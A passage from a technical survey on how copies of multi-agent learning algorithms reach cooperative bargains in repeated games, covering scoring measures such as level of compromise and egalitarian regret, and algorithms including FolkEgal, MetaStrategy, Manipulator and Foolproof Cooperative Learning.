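A designer cannot combine all the best features in this table, because security conflicts with learning equilibrium. Powers and colleagues show this with Chicken. Suppose a secure learner meets a partner who holds firm in every round. To average its maximin value of 2, the learner has to yield in almost every round, and the partner then gets 3.5. Two copies of the secure learner cannot both earn 3.5, so at least one of their users would do better by switching to an algorithm that always holds firm.

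To discourage this switch, the learner would also have to hold firm, earning 1 instead of 2 for as long as the partner persists. The prisoner's dilemma does not pose this problem, because defection both punishes a defector and guarantees the maximin value. In Chicken, a designer must choose between protecting the learner from loss and deterring partners from exploiting it. Powers and colleagues chose protection, arguing that an opponent who knows how the learner works may use that knowledge to reach a good joint outcome in many games where cooperation is possible, and that the maximin value limits the damage elsewhere.

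## How is the gap between reached and achievable payoffs measured?

Most of the criteria in the previous section are tests that a learner passes or fails, but experiments rarely give such clear results. Two copies of a learner may cooperate in nine runs out of ten, or do well in the stag hunt and badly in Chicken, so researchers who want to compare learners need a score.

Researchers compare a player's average payoff with a floor, which represents play without cooperation, and a ceiling, which represents a good deal. They then average the resulting scores over a set of games. The comparison is needed because the same average payoff can be good in one game and poor in another. In the versions of the games that Crandall and Goodrich used in 2011, with payoffs from 0 to 1, an average of 0.5 is the most that both players can get in Shapley's game but only the maximin value in the stag hunt.

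For one player in one game, the choice of floor and ceiling does not affect how learners rank, because rescaling payoffs between two fixed points preserves their order. The choice can change the ranking when a researcher combines scores across players or games.

### The formulas

The level of compromise uses the maximin value $v_i$ as its floor and the player's payoff in the Nash bargaining solution, $v_i^{NBS}$, as its ceiling. If $\bar r_i$ is player $i$'s long-run average payoff, then

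$$\ell_i = \frac{\bar r_i - v_i + 1}{v_i^{NBS} - v_i + 1}$$

With payoffs between 0 and 1, the score lies between 0 and 2, and it equals 1 when the player gets its Nash bargaining payoff. The added 1s prevent division by zero in competitive games, where the bargaining solution gives a player no more than its maximin value. Because of them, a player that gets only its maximin value scores 0.71 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.86 in Shapley's game and 1 in matching pennies, rather than 0.

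Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2019), in *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games*, measure the shortfall from the egalitarian bargaining solution instead. They add up each player's shortfall over all $T$ rounds of self-play and keep the larger of the two totals:

$$R_T = \max_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(v_i^{EBS} - r_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $v_i^{EBS}$ is the player's egalitarian payoff and $r_{i,t}$ is its payoff in round $t$. Unlike external regret, this measure compares the learner with a fixed target that does not depend on the partner's actual moves.

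Economists who study pricing algorithms use the profit gain, which takes competition as the floor and monopoly as the ceiling:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit, $\pi^N$ is the profit in the one-shot equilibrium, and $\pi^M$ is the profit when the firms set prices as a single monopolist would. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) calculates the measure for each firm and for the firms together. When the firms have equal opportunities, the joint measure is the average of the individual ones.

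For their 2026 benchmark of language models, Sinishaw and colleagues use a two-sided score based on the players' joint payoff, $a$:

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

$N$ is the joint payoff in the worst symmetric one-shot equilibrium, $O$ is the highest joint payoff in any cell of the table, and $W$ is the lowest. The score is 0 at $N$, 1 at $O$ and −1 at $W$. In a constant-sum game, such as matching pennies, all three are equal and the score is undefined, so the benchmark includes such games only as controls.

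The last method needs no theory of what the players could achieve. Powers and Shoham divided each algorithm's average payoff in a game by the highest average that any algorithm in their tournament reached in that game. The benchmark therefore depends on which algorithms entered. Suppose two copies of an algorithm defect throughout a prisoner's dilemma and earn 0.2 each, when cooperation would have earned them 0.6 each. They score 33% if the best entrant earned 0.6, but 100% if every entrant defected. The method also measures payoffs from zero, so adding 1 to every payoff raises the 33% score to 75% (1.2/1.6), even though the players' incentives are unchanged.

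### One game, four outcomes

In Crandall and Goodrich's 2011 prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. The maximin value and the one-shot equilibrium payoff are both 0.2, and both bargaining solutions give each player 0.6. The level of compromise is therefore $(\bar r_i + 0.8)/1.4$. The table shows scores for four ways two copies might play this game forever.

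| Outcome | Payoffs | Level of compromise of each player | Average level of compromise | Egalitarian regret per round | Profit gain of each player | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6, 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.93, 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.1 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| One always exploits the other | 1, 0 | 1.29, 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.6 | 2, −0.5 | 0.75 |
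| Both defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The level of compromise is 0.71 when both players defect, even though neither has gained anything from the other. It therefore shouldn't be read as 71% of the way to a good deal. The two-sided score and the profit gain are easier to interpret here because both are 0 for mutual defection.

Permanent exploitation has an average level of compromise of 0.93 and a two-sided score of 0.75, the same as when the players take turns. But the victim gets 0, less than the 0.2 it could have guaranteed itself by defecting. Egalitarian regret counts only the player who has fallen further behind, so it ranks permanent exploitation below mutual defection, while the joint scores rank it well above mutual defection.

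A joint score can rank exploitation above a fair outcome. In an example by Tossou and colleagues, each player gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only the column player defects, the row player gets 0.1 and the column player gets 1.8. If only the row player defects, the row player gets 1.8 and the column player gets 0. The highest total is 1.9, when only the column player defects, but the row player's 0.1 is then well below its maximin value of 0.3. Playing that outcome forever has a two-sided score of 1. The egalitarian solution alternates between the two unequal outcomes in nearly equal shares and gives each player a little over 0.92, but its two-sided score is only 0.96.

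*Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024) accounts for unequal outcomes by combining the firms' profit gains through a generalised mean with exponent ½, which averages the square roots of the gains and squares the result. In the table's third row, counting the victim's negative gain as zero, this gives $\left((\sqrt{2}+0)/2\right)^2 = 0.5$, compared with 0.75 for taking turns. The paper rejects a stricter mean that falls to zero whenever one firm gains nothing, because it would score a market as fully competitive even if the other firms were making large extra profits. That choice is reasonable for detecting harm to customers, but 0.5 is too high for measuring whether two copies have reached a deal that both would accept, since the victim would have done better alone.

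Any report on self-play should therefore give each player's average payoff, its maximin value, and its own level of compromise or profit gain. The two-sided score cannot be split between the players, so researchers should report both payoffs with it. They also have to compare the players within each run before averaging over runs. If each copy exploits the other in half of the runs, and the exploiter gets 1 while the other gets 0, both average 0.5. Neither then appears to fall below 0.2, although one does in every run. Averaging the lower payoff from each run gives 0, which reveals the low payoffs.

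### Comparing scores across games

The same difference in score can represent very different amounts of success in different games. Suppose that copies of learner A reach full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but get only ⅓ each in Shapley's game. Copies of learner B cooperate in a quarter of the rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and defect in the rest, for an average of 0.3 each, and take turns perfectly in Shapley's game. A has the higher average level of compromise, 0.93 to 0.89, but B has the higher average two-sided score, 0.63 to 0.50. The level of compromise favors A because missing the entire compromise lowers it by only 0.14 in Shapley's game, compared with 0.29 in the prisoner's dilemma.

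The level of compromise also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying the 2011 prisoner's dilemma by 5 gives the 2005 version, with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The strategic problem is the same, but mutual defection would score 0.33 instead of 0.71. Scores are comparable only if every game uses the same range of payoffs, as Crandall and Goodrich's 2011 games do.

The two-sided score is unaffected by such changes, but it uses different scales above and below zero. In the 2005 version of Chicken, the symmetric equilibrium has a joint payoff of 5.33, the best cell has 6 and the worst has 2. Raising the joint payoff by ⅓ from equilibrium adds 0.5 to the score, while lowering it by ⅓ subtracts only 0.1. A model that does slightly better than equilibrium half the time and slightly worse the other half will therefore have a clearly positive average score.

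Setting the zero point at the worst symmetric equilibrium matters most in games with several equilibria. The 2005 stag hunt has three, with payoffs of 2, 2.88 and 4 for each player. Two players who randomise according to the middle equilibrium score 0.44, and two who play the best one score 1. Players can therefore get a positive score in this game by reaching one of the better equilibria, without doing better than all of them.

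Pricing studies have a similar problem because they use the same formula with different inputs. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) applies it to profits and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) to prices. Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make, and total demand is $1-p$ at price $p$. The competitive price is 0, the monopoly price is ½ and total profit is $p(1-p)$. At a price of ¼, the index is ½ when calculated from prices but ¾ when calculated from profits, because profit changes little near the monopoly price. The profit index's sensitivity to price also depends on the number of firms. *Market Signal Injection* calculates that, near the competitive price, a small price cut by all firms lowers the index about one and a half times as much in its two-firm market as in its three-firm market.

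### Choosing the games

Crandall and Goodrich tested self-play on ten games, each chosen to pose a known difficulty, and on random games with two to five actions per player. Failures are easy to interpret in hand-picked games, but the choice of games also determines how much each difficulty counts.

The choice of games made a large difference in their tournaments, where each learner played every other learner and copies of itself. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, had the second-highest average payoff of 17 algorithms over twelve selected games, but the lowest of 16 in random common-interest games. The algorithms' average payoffs were also closer together in the random games. In the common-interest class, they ranged only from 0.913 to 0.968, so a small difference in payoff could produce a large difference in rank.

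Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues argue in *Run the GAMUT* that filling payoff tables with random numbers leaves out the games people care about. They searched several hundred books and papers and found 122 sets of games that researchers had considered interesting. Drawing payoffs uniformly at random has zero probability of producing a game from any of these sets. In the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two players' payoffs must match exactly, and independent draws from a continuous range almost never do.

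Random sampling does only slightly better when just the order of the payoffs has to be right. Each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 combinations. Four of these are prisoner's dilemmas, differing only in how the actions are labelled, so one random two-action game in 144 has the required order. A sample of 50 games has about a 70% chance of containing none.

GAMUT, software built by Nudelman and colleagues, has 35 generators that produce games with a chosen structure. Its prisoner's dilemma generator, for example, draws four payoffs subject to the inequalities that define the game. In a test of three learning algorithms on games from 13 generators, no algorithm was best on all of them. The ranking also depended on the measure. Minimax-Q, which plays the maximin strategy for its current payoff estimates, looked much weaker when Nudelman and colleagues counted how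 often each algorithm earned at least as much as its opponent than when they compared median payoffs. That count is a poor test of cooperation because a player that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma can never earn less than its opponent, and so would get a perfect score.

When each player has two actions, a researcher can avoid sampling games. *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (2019) uses every structurally distinct game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes, and reports results separately for games with and without conflict. The researcher therefore doesn't choose which games to include, but rankings omit the size of the payoffs, which can determine whether cooperation is stable. If the ranks themselves serve as payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma has values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and Pavlov is not an equilibrium at any discount factor below 1, as with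 the 2005 payoffs.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) is the largest comparison of these designs' effects, pairing 11 algorithms in every combination on 600 games from 13 GAMUT generators. Across all the games, low external regret went with high payoffs for every algorithm. The relationship was reversed for all but one algorithm in the Traveler's Dilemma, where players gain by undercutting each other and the only one-shot equilibrium is among the worst outcomes. The overall result would seem to support regret as a measure of success, but more than half of the games had a single one-shot equilibrium, and the result might have been different with more games like the Traveler's Dilemma.

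Averages over classes can hide failures as well as reversals. In the benchmark by Sinishaw and colleagues, the language model Gemma 3 12B averages 0.26 over games with two actions, which suggests moderate success, but its scores by type of game range from 0.76 in Chicken to below −0.5 in games where the players must choose different actions.

Repeated runs of the same game can differ just as widely. Zawadzki and colleagues ran each pairing once per game, because testing more games gives a more precise overall average than repeating the same ones. They acknowledge that studying randomised algorithms in individual games would require many runs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports 100 runs of one market, in which most profit gains were around 40% but about one in ten exceeded 50%. The paper cautions that high profits may come from chaotic or unconditionally high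 prices. Only a further test, such as making one firm cut its price and watching the other's response, can show whether the firms are enforcing a deal.

### The end of learning or the whole run

Most experiments discard the early rounds. Crandall and Goodrich scored self-play on the last 10,000 of 300,000 rounds, Powers and Shoham used the last 20,000 of 200,000, and both GAMUT studies of learning used the last 10,000 of 100,000. Nudelman and colleagues did this to estimate the quality of the learned behaviour while limiting the effect of each algorithm's learning speed.

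For a user whose algorithm learns while it is in use, the discarded rounds are real losses. If two copies defect for 290,000 rounds of the 2011 prisoner's dilemma and then cooperate for 10,000, their level of compromise measured at the end is 1. Over the whole run, it is 0.72, and each copy averages 0.21 with an egalitarian regret of 116,000. DiGiovanni and Zell warn that an algorithm proven to converge in polynomial time can incur significant losses while its copies are still coordinating.

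Tossou and colleagues show that some of this loss is unavoidable when players don't know the payoffs in advance and observe them with noise. For any algorithm, there are games in which total egalitarian regret over $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. Regret per round then falls no faster than $T^{-1/3}$, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes at least a thousand times as many rounds.

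A tiny change in payoffs can greatly change the egalitarian target. Suppose that both maximin values are 0 and that the players can choose between payoffs of (½, 1) and (½ + ε, ½ + ε). For any ε above zero, the egalitarian solution is the equal outcome, because it gives the worse-off player more. At ε = 0, the solution jumps to (½, 1), and the second player's target doubles. Players must therefore spend many rounds measuring a small difference or risk a large loss to one of them.

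Whole-run measures combine how fast a pair learns with how good its final arrangement is, so two copies that quickly settle for a poor deal can average more over 1,000 rounds than a pair that is still searching for a good one. A graph of each player's payoff over time separates learning speed from the quality of the final arrangement, as does reporting the same score for an early and a late period.

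### Disappointment

The scores so far compare a learner with a target calculated from the game. In *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, Crandall (2014) instead compares it with the best it could have done against its actual partner. The learner has a set of strategies $\Phi$ to choose from. For each strategy $\phi$, $u_t(\phi)$ is what it would have earned in round $t$ if the learner had followed it from the start and the partner had reacted accordingly. Total disappointment is

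$$D_T = \max_{\phi \in \Phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(\phi) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

The idea is the same as in policy regret, except that $\Phi$ can contain whole learning algorithms as well as fixed actions.

Crandall illustrates how disappointment differs from external regret with 20 rounds of the 2011 prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, where $\Phi$ contains only constant cooperation and constant defection. Constant cooperation earns 0.6 per round. Constant defection earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each of the other 19, an average of 0.24. A learner that always defects has an average disappointment of 0.36 but no external regret. A learner that always cooperates has no disappointment, but its external regret is 0.4 per round because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 1 each time.

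For a given partner, game and number of rounds, the first term of the formula is constant, so lower disappointment always means a higher payoff. Crandall calls a measure with this property payoff comparable, and shows that external regret lacks it. Experienced regret, an earlier alternative, also lacks it. This measure compares the learner's average payoff with the average it received while using its most successful strategy, and a learner can lower that benchmark by using a good strategy badly. If it never cooperates for long enough for its partner to start cooperating, its average payoff from cooperation will be low, and it will seem to have missed nothing. After 50,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against one adaptive partner, all the algorithms Crandall tested had low experienced regret but very different payoffs.

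Disappointment can be calculated for a run of any length. Crandall concentrates on the first 1,000 rounds because many real interactions last only tens or hundreds. The calculation requires replaying the game with the partner's algorithm, so a learner facing an unknown partner cannot use disappointment to guide its play.

No learner can guarantee low disappointment against every partner either, because, as in the previous section, some partners permanently penalize a wrong opening. In Crandall's example, the partner keeps cooperating after round 100 only if the learner's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence. A learner that does not know the sequence will almost certainly end up with 0.2 per round, when it could have averaged nearly 1.

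Disappointment has a more basic limitation as a measure of cooperation between copies. It ranks algorithms reliably only when they face the same partner, and in self-play, changing the algorithm also changes the partner. Two copies that always defect have no disappointment and no repeated policy regret, even though each would earn 0.4 more per round if both cooperated. Disappointment measures what one user could have gained if only that user had chosen differently, so it misses gains that require both copies to change. Measuring those gains requires a joint outcome as the benchmark, such as a bargaining solution.

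## How do copies reach a bargain when all payoffs are known?

If two copies know the whole payoff table, they can calculate a good deal before the first round, but each needs a response in case the other doesn't follow it. DiGiovanni and Zell found that most algorithms with proven success both in self-play and against other players follow one pattern, "propose, then adapt". Each copy computes a joint plan and plays its own half. If the partner doesn't play the other half, the copy punishes the partner, learns a better reply or falls back on its maximin strategy.

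### A plan backed by a threat

In *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2005), Littman and Stone turned the folk theorem into a practical method, which they first presented in 2003. Given the payoff table of a two-player game, their algorithm finds an equilibrium of the repeated game in polynomial time. At the time, nobody knew whether an equilibrium of the one-shot game could also be found in polynomial time.

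A set of lecture slides, Duke University's *Repeated games*, gives a simplified version:

1. For each player, compute the maximin value and the strategy with which the partner can hold the player to it.
2. Find a pair of average payoffs that the players can produce and that gives each at least its maximin value.
3. Rotate through the outcomes that produce this pair. If one player departs from the rotation, the other punishes it forever.

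Step 1 is fast because each threat comes from a zero-sum game, which linear programming solves. Step 2 doesn't specify which deal to choose, so it allows even the payoffs from two maximin strategies, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. To get a good result, a designer has to add a rule for choosing the deal, such as a bargaining solution. The slides describe Littman and Stone's own equilibrium as "nicer" and subgame-perfect, which means that carrying out the threat is also in the punisher's interest.

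As in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the punishment can be temporary. Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, follow Littman and Stone in calculating how many rounds are enough:

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{V^d - V^c}{V^c - V^r} \right\rceil$$

Here $V^c$ is what a player gets by cooperating, $V^d$ is the most it can get by deviating, and $V^r$ is what it gets while its partner punishes it. In the 2005 prisoner's dilemma, the punishment length is $K = (5-3)/(3-1) = 1$. A defector gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. A player whose share is barely above its maximin value loses little in each round of punishment, so the punishment must be long. Balanced deals are therefore easier to enforce as well as fairer.

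The method doesn't extend easily to larger groups. *On The Equilibria of Alternating Move Games* (2010) cites a proof that, when three or more players move simultaneously, no algorithm can efficiently approximate a repeated-game equilibrium to any desired accuracy unless P = PPAD. If P = PPAD, a whole class of problems, including finding one-shot equilibria, could be solved efficiently.

### Games with many states

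In many problems a round is itself a sequence of moves, as when two robots cross a room. Writing such a round as a payoff table would require a row for every possible strategy, and even the simplest kind of strategy can have exponentially many versions. FolkEgal, which Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) describe in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, avoids the table and aims for the egalitarian bargaining solution:

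1. It computes each player's maximin value and the partner's punishment strategy, as before.
2. It finds the joint plan that is best for each player. This is an ordinary planning problem, because the algorithm can treat the two players as one decision-maker.
3. If the best plan for one player still gives that player the smaller gain, that plan is the egalitarian solution and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, it weights the players' payoffs so that the two plans score equally, and looks for a plan with a higher weighted total. The new plan replaces whichever old one favours the same player, and the step repeats.
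5. The players alternate between the last two plans in the proportion that makes their gains equal, and punish any departure.

Each repetition of step 4 at least halves the area in which a better deal could lie. The error bound shrinks with the square root of that area, so twenty repetitions reduce it about a thousandfold.

Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five games in which two players move around a grid. Reaching a goal earns 100 points and ends the round, so both players score only if they arrive at the same time. Each move loses a player 1 point, or 10 in the asymmetric game. They compared FolkEgal with three other methods. The cautious one assumes that the partner is hostile, and the optimistic one assumes that the partner will help. The third computes a correlated equilibrium in each state, which lets the players coordinate their random choices.

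| Grid game | Cautious | Optimistic | Correlated equilibrium | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | −200, −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

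In the compromise game, neither player can reach its goal unless the other steps aside. Cautious players stand still to avoid the penalty for useless moves, while optimistic players keep running into each other. The correlated-equilibrium method found a plan that surprised Munoz de Cote and Littman, in which one player stands in the other's goal until the other has walked to a corner where both are equally far from their own goals, and then both set off. FolkEgal found a shorter plan in which one player moves between the goals, the other waits beside its own, and they arrive together after five steps. The players swap roles each round because one role is penalized slightly more.

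The egalitarian target can leave one player worse off. In the asymmetric game, FolkEgal raises the first player's payoff by about 5 compared with the correlated equilibrium and lowers the second's by about 5, with almost no change in the total.

FolkEgal computes a strategy for each player from the full rules and both players' payoffs, so it is a planner rather than a learner. Two copies running separately will carry out the same deal only if they also settle arbitrary details the same way, such as who takes the more favorable role first.

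### An opening demand and a safety net

Powers and Shoham designed their 2004 algorithm, MetaStrategy, for a player that knows the payoffs but not who its partner is. Its opening proposal is BullyMixed, the stationary strategy that earns the player the most if the partner gives its best reply.

In the game of Up and Down from earlier sections, the row player gets 3 from Up and 4 from Down if the column player chooses Right, and 1 and 2 if it chooses Left. The column player gets 2 from Right against Up, 1 from Left against Down, and nothing otherwise. If the row player chooses Up with probability $p$, the column player expects $2p$ from Right and $1-p$ from Left, so Right is a best reply once $p$ reaches ⅓. As the row player, BullyMixed therefore plays Up a third of the time and earns 3⅔, while the column player gets ⅔, its maximin value.

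MetaStrategy then proceeds as follows:

1. It plays BullyMixed for a fixed number of rounds.
2. It continues for a second period. If its recent average falls short of what BullyMixed should earn, it switches with a certain probability in each round to a best reply to the partner's past behaviour.
3. It compares how often the partner chose each action early on and recently. If the frequencies are close, it treats the partner as stationary and chooses the best reply. If they differ but BullyMixed is earning its target, it keeps BullyMixed. Otherwise it keeps updating its best reply to the partner's recent moves.
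4. It plays the chosen strategy for the rest of the game, but uses its maximin strategy for a while whenever its average falls too far below its maximin value.

The random switch in step 2 lets copies resolve a conflict. In the 2005 version of Chicken, BullyMixed always holds firm, so two copies start by earning 1 each. Eventually one of them, determined by chance, switches and yields. The other then gets 3.5, which meets its target, so it stays firm while its partner gets 2.

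Powers and Shoham entered MetaStrategy in a tournament on games from GAMUT, with 200,000 rounds per match. Its ten rivals were six learners and four fixed strategies. The learners included Q-learning, Hyper-Q (a variant of Q-learning that uses an estimate of the partner's strategy as its state) and a form of fictitious play. The fixed strategies were the maximin strategy, a randomly chosen stationary strategy, BullyMixed and an earlier Bully that doesn't randomise.

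MetaStrategy earned the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. BullyMixed did better against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy did against itself, because MetaStrategy always yields to a bully strategy and so gives up the better outcome in games like Chicken. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, and both bully strategies finished near the bottom.

Powers and Shoham explain that copies of Hyper-Q sometimes reached outcomes with high joint payoffs that MetaStrategy never considers. MetaStrategy chooses only among stationary strategies aimed at one-shot equilibria. In Chicken, the average payoff across its two copies is 2.75, although each would get 3 if both yielded. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's best reply to any stationary strategy is to defect, so BullyMixed also defects.

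### Better offers and a handshake

Manipulator, which Powers and Shoham introduced in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), keeps this structure but makes an offer that depends on the partner's last move. The offer, called Godfather, has a target action for the partner that gives the partner more than its maximin value. If the partner plays any other action, Godfather holds it down to that value until it plays the target action again. Manipulator also replaces the best reply to stationary partners with a best reply to partners that remember the last $k$ rounds, such as tit-for-tat.

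According to DiGiovanni and Zell, Manipulator chooses the offer that is best for its own user among those the partner has reason to accept. In the 2005 prisoner's dilemma, suppose it cooperates with probability $x$ while the partner cooperates, and defects after a defection. Over two rounds, a partner that always cooperates gets $6x$, while one that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets $5x + (1-x) = 1+4x$ and then 0. Cooperating is at least as good when $6x \ge 1+4x$, so $x$ must be at least ½. The greediest acceptable offer, $x = ½$, gives Manipulator 4 per round and its partner 1.5. Since both copies open with this demand, one must give way before either benefits. The resulting deal is efficient but unequal, and it averages 2.75 per player, compared with 3 under mutual cooperation.

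In Powers and Shoham's tests, Manipulator nevertheless earned more in self-play than any other algorithm, and it did best overall in nearly every game. Plain Godfather did better than Manipulator in the prisoner's dilemma and a relative of Chicken, because it sends a clearer signal by not exploring and waits longer for its partner to adapt. This inflexibility hurt Godfather in games where a player has to adapt to its partner. Manipulator was weaker in the most competitive games, such as matching pennies, where it has no deal to offer.

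Learning about partners with memory takes a long time. The training period in Manipulator's guarantee grows exponentially with the length of the partner's memory, $k$, because it depends on $|A|^k/\lambda$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\lambda$ is the smallest probability with which the partner plays any action.

In 2007, Powers and colleagues gave copies an explicit way to recognise each other. In their algorithm, PCM(S), each copy repeats one action for a set number of rounds and then repeats another, a pattern that a stationary player is very unlikely to produce by chance. The copies then look for the sequence of play with the highest total payoff that gives each of them at least its maximin value. If they pick different sequences, they switch at random towards the one that more copies are using.

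In two-player GAMUT games, copies of PCM(S) earned an average payoff of 0.496, while the next best algorithm, Q-learning, earned 0.400. The gap was wider with four players, 0.559 to 0.340, because uncoordinated learners are less likely to find a good joint outcome by chance. These results depend on the handshake, so they don't show that PCM(S) could reach the same bargains with an agent that isn't a copy of it.

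*Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) describes PCM(A), a version of this algorithm for partners with memory, as the only algorithm known to meet all three of Powers and Shoham's guarantees against such partners. The paper's own algorithm, CMLeS, also responds well to partners with memory, but its copies settle on a one-shot equilibrium and so defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

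### Learning the payoffs first

The algorithms so far are given the payoff table. Copies that aren't given it must explore. When one copy tries an action to learn its payoff, this can look to another like breaking the deal. Copies with different payoff estimates may also calculate different deals.

Tossou and colleagues solve both problems with UCRG, an algorithm for two players whose rewards are noisy but visible to both. The copies see the same data and make the same calculations, so they always agree on the current plan, including what to explore. After playing a combination of actions $N$ times, they estimate each player's average reward for it within a margin of

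$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The copies then assume every reward is at the top of its margin of error and compute the egalitarian solution of that optimistic game. Combinations of actions they have seldom tried have wide margins and so look attractive, which leads the copies to try them. They recalculate whenever the number of times they have played any one combination doubles.

Tossou and colleagues prove that an egalitarian plan never needs more than two combinations of actions. In the previous section's game, where mutual cooperation gives 0.8 each but the players do better by taking turns, the column player exploits the row player in 18 of every 35 rounds, and the roles reverse in the other 17. The copies can follow this schedule without a random signal because each plays its part in whichever combination is furthest behind its planned share of rounds.

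The total shortfall of UCRG's copies from the egalitarian solution grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, which nearly matches the lower bound from the previous section. But the constants are large. In a game with two actions per player, the main term of the bound is

$$12\,(4\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a player cannot lose more than $T$ in $T$ rounds, and this term stays above $T$ until about round 78,000. The copies may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it in shorter games. UCRG also has to be told whether its partner is a copy. If the partner is not, UCRG plays for its maximin value and does not try to bargain.

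Jacq and colleagues' algorithm, Foolproof Cooperative Learning (FCL), responds to partners that break the deal. It handles games with many states and any number of players if the game is symmetric, meaning that swapping the players changes nothing. Each copy uses Q-learning to estimate three kinds of value: the total reward if everyone cooperates, what each player would get while the others punish it, and what each player could get by deviating while the others cooperate. The copies need these values to calculate $K$, the length of the punishment. They maximise the total reward and rotate roles from one episode to the next, so each gets an equal share.

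FCL has copies explore at the same time so that they don't punish each other for exploring. They share the seed of a pseudo-random number generator, which determines when they all try random actions. Any departure from the plan at another time counts as defection. Jacq and colleagues prove that FCL is a learning equilibrium in symmetric games, so no user gains in the long run by switching to another algorithm while the rest keep FCL.

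FCL was tested against two selfish learners, Q-learning and a policy-gradient method, in four matrix games and four grid games. Over 20 runs of each, neither learner scored higher against FCL than another FCL player did. Punishing for one round more than $K$ made FCL much more robust. This makes sense in the prisoner's dilemma, where one round of punishment only cancels the gain from defecting and a second turns the gain into a loss. In a three-player game about sharing a cake, a Q-learner facing two FCL players learned to take its fair third, although robbing the others would have earned it ½ in a single round.

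FCL also faces the conflict between security and learning equilibrium. In Jacq and colleagues' version of Chicken, swerving guarantees a player a payoff of 1. Against a partner that always drives straight, FCL with $K = 1$ also drives straight every second round, so it averages only ½.

### What the copies have to share

All these methods require each copy to know or observe the other's payoffs, and all copies to use the same rule for choosing a deal. Copies of one program meet the second condition only if the rule selects a single deal. If two FCL copies aimed at different cooperative solutions, each would treat the other as a defector, and DiGiovanni and Zell warn that the two could keep punishing each other. FCL also needs a shared seed and assumes that players don't defect in groups.

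*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) later strengthened parts of this approach. It defines equilibria by how much regret each player may have. For any such equilibrium, a designer can build a pair of algorithms that reach it when they play each other and keep their regret guarantees against arbitrary opponents. But if both players must have no external regret in the prisoner's dilemma, the only outcome they can reach is mutual defection.

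The same limit applies to faster learning methods. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (Yorulmaz and Basar, 2025) improved the convergence rate in games with many states from $\log^5 T/T$ to $\log T/T$. This is far faster than UCRG's rate of roughly $T^{-1/3}$, but the method converges to a weaker kind of solution. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player would gain by committing to one fixed action while the others kept to their part of the joint plan. In a single-state prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection satisfies this condition.

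Threats also depend on the partner staying. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) studies players who can leave after a betrayal and start again with someone new. An equilibrium can then require "hazing", a period of low payoffs at the start of each relationship. In the 2005 prisoner's dilemma, suppose new partners defect for $n$ rounds before cooperating. A player who betrays each partner at the first chance averages $(n+5)/(n+1)$ per round, which is 3 for $n=1$ and 2⅓ for $n=2$. Two rounds of hazing therefore make betrayal worse than cooperation for a patient player, but honest players have to go through them too.

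Bargaining is harder when payoffs are hidden. A copy that can't see its partner's rewards can't calculate an efficient deal in advance, and DiGiovanni and Zell point out that it also doesn't know which of its actions would punish the partner. Powers and colleagues named cooperation without this knowledge as the major challenge in relaxing their assumptions. These copies have to search for a good outcome, using only their own payoffs to decide when to stop.

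## Why do high initial expectations help copies find cooperation?

Copies that see only their own payoffs need a reason to keep searching for a better outcome. The simplest way to provide one is to have each copy store the payoff it expects and try something else when it earns less. A starting expectation above any payoff from mutual defection forces the copies to move on from that outcome, whereas with a low one they may settle there the first time they reach it.

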